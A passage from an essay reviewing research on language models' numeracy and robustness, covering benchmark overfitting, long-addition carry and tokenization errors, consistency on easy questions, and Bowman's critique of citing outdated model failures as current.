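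In 2024, Scale AI released GSM1k, a set of roughly a thousand new problems that people wrote to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. Several families of models scored noticeably lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had overfitted to the old ones, while the leading models scored about the same on both. The comparison depends on how well the writers matched the difficulty. Templates control difficulty more tightly but produce less varied problems.

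Ni reports that GPT-5.4 solved 96.8 percent of GSM-Symbolic's problems and 94.3 percent of a harder version with an added clause, which leaves little room for a large drop. Oddly, Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on the harder version (85.5 percent) than on the main one (75.7 percent). Gemini 3, on its lowest reasoning setting, scored only 26.4 percent, although gemma-2-27b-it, a far weaker model from 2024, had solved 87.6 percent of such variants. Ni interprets the low scores as difficulty in using numerical skill inside a text, but a fault in the prompt or in how he extracted the answers seems at least as likely.

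### Adding two long numbers

Leading models have also made mistakes in plain addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two random numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers got longer, and most models already made some errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short program, and its few errors came from not using the program or miscopying the result.

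Most of the mistakes are recognisable errors in long addition. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left gets 5,679,006. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. For 127 + 232, a wrong carry from 7 + 2 gives 369 instead of 359.

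These two types accounted for 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 percent of GPT-5's. An error counted as misalignment only if at least the first six digits of the answer matched a shifted sum, which a random answer would do about 0.002 percent of the time.

The misalignments partly reflect how a model divides a number into tokens. GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits, with any one or two left over in a shorter group at the end. It was more accurate on long numbers when their length was a multiple of three, leaving no short group. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also seem to use groups of three, most often shifted a number by three places. Wallace and colleagues suspected in 2019 that splitting numbers into pieces hurt BERT's performance. The GPT-5 result is more specific because it comes from testing the same model on numbers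 of neighbouring lengths.

Close carry errors looked more like random slips. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting a sum with *n* close carries right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns involve a close carry, so a 20-digit sum has around 4 and a 75-digit sum around 15. With an error rate of 2 percent, the model would get about 92 percent of 20-digit sums right but 74 percent of 75-digit ones. Bie and colleagues found that this formula often fitted the errors well, though near the end of the number several models were more accurate than it predicts.

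Getting one carry in fifty wrong is a different kind of failure from relying on a shortcut such as word matching, which fails whenever the words are misleading. A model that makes occasional carry errors has most of a correct procedure but applies it unreliably. The research that found heuristic neurons in Llama does not settle how these models add long numbers, because it covered only answers short enough to produce in a single step.

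Somewhat newer models had the same weakness unless they reasoned at length. Ni tested them on 44 combinations of numerical task and number format, with ordinary and longer inputs. GPT-5.4 scored 76.6 percent on the ordinary inputs and 40.2 percent on the longer ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 82.2 to 50.0. Gemini 3 fell from 92.5 to 63.4 at its lowest reasoning setting, but only from 86.4 to 85.0 at its highest, which used about 21 times as many tokens.

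"Shortcut" can also mean an arithmetic trick that is valid when the numbers suit it, such as working out 98 × 5 as 500 − 10. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often calculate step by step when such a trick would be quicker, but also apply these tricks to problems where they do not work.

### Right once and right every time

Current models prove research-level theorems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists recent examples of progress, including AI-assisted, formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem, on the motion of fluids, and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in the proof-checking language Lean. The 2019 scores are out of date, and BERT's 0 percent on subject-object swaps doesn't show what current models can do.

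Models that do well on hard questions can still be unreliable on easy ones, however. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, those five averaged 85.8 percent. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 percent. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between being right at least once and being right consistently was 80 points.

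Some drop in score is inevitable when several answers must all be right. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four questions in a row right about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). The lower score is still the relevant one for someone who wants to give a model a routine task without checking the results.

The exam also makes models look less reliable than they would be on easy questions in general. An original question could be included only if at least one of five models available in spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. This resembles the adversarial selection that Phang and colleagues had criticised, although using five models from three companies is less likely to disadvantage one developer than using a single model.

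The results have little to do with numeracy. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and only 12 of the 544 questions are about general arithmetic. The exam's design is closer to that of HANS and the contrast sets, because it tests whether a model still answers correctly after a small change to the question.

### Old failures in the present tense

Researchers often keep citing findings about old models after newer models have replaced them. Sam Bowman, the linguist who had said that BERT learned something substantial about language, named this problem "underclaiming" in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). He argued that researchers were so wary of hype that they had begun to describe current systems as weaker than they were. One common way they did this was to cite an older system's failure without saying which system had failed.

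His main example is Jia and Liang's 2017 reading-comprehension test, where added sentences lowered the best model's F1 score from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, fell only from 89 to 69 on the same test, making about half as many errors as the earlier model. Yet papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about neural networks in general. Linzen's 2020 essay on better leaderboards, for example, used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

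Slow publication makes this worse. Bowman took ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference and found that none studied a model newer than the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. Someone reading that literature would compare the successes of the latest models with the weaknesses of models nearly three years older. The difference could be large. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96 percent.

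He thought the consequences went beyond bad scholarship. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to believe researchers who call it broken, and may ignore their accurate warnings about bias. People who underestimate current systems will also prepare poorly for more capable ones. He proposed that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

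By this standard, later papers cite the HANS result with varying care:

- Madaan and colleagues write that "BERT-style models" did poorly on it and describe the test as adversarial, which meets most of the standard.
- *When Does Meaning Backfire?* attributes the overlap bias to models trained on MNLI. That identifies the training data, but not the age or strength of the models.
- *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists word overlap in NLI among the causes of failure in a survey of large language models. The entry names neither a model nor a study, so a reader could easily assume that the bias is typical of current systems.
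- Bowman himself cites HANS in his opening paragraph as evidence that "widely-used models are surprisingly brittle", without naming the models. BERT was still widely used then, but the phrase has aged in just the way he warns about.

A careful writer could cite the result in one sentence by saying that BERT and three weaker models, all trained on MNLI, usually accepted invalid hypotheses on a test designed to make word matching fail.

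Citing the numeracy paper by Wallace and colleagues as proof that models cannot handle numbers would have been wrong even in 2019, because its findings about embeddings were largely positive. The failure it reports on DROP was NAQANet's, and later systems scored far higher. Ni errs by leaving out the 2019 result. His discussion of number probes starts with work from 2023, while his introduction suggests that language models process numbers "as semantic tokens rather than as mathematical values".

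General claims about arithmetic often have the same fault. In their 2026 survey, Song and colleagues write that language models "quickly fail in arithmetic as operands increase", citing work from 2023 and 2024. The 2026 results for long numbers support a version of that claim, but only for models that answer without running code or reasoning at length. Ni writes that leading models "routinely" get simple size comparisons wrong, and gives 9.11 and 9.9 as an example. In his own tests, every model did better on the group of tasks that includes such comparisons than on calculation.

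Other papers draw conclusions about all language models from a failed test. *Semantic Deception* (2025) reports that models struggled with a trivial addition when the wording carried misleading associations, and attributes this to "the nature of LLMs". *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) treats failure on a reworded arithmetic problem as a sign that the model had grasped only the template of the question. That may be true of a particular model, but a model can also fail a reworded problem because it miscalculates, and a different model may not fail it at all.

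Bowman's case is also limited, because he collected examples of misleading citations without measuring how common they are, and because newer models don't always do better. Llama 2 70B came out more than four years after BERT and was far larger, yet with three examples in its prompt it did worse than BERT on the non-entailed pairs in HANS. It is therefore as unsafe to assume that progress has fixed an old failure as to assume that it hasn't. Bowman notes that researchers deliberately repeat successes from one generation of models to the next but seldom repeat failures, so there is often no recent result to compare with an old failure.

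He also defends the work whose citations he criticises, arguing that surprising failures like those on HANS led researchers to propose more careful ways of testing, including CheckList and contrast sets. Those methods do not depend on BERT's scores. Yuan and colleagues reused the HANS pairs five years later, and separating the scores by label still distinguished a real improvement from a change in which answer the model gave more often. Running the same test on a 2026 model would take little work, and the result would be better to cite than BERT's.
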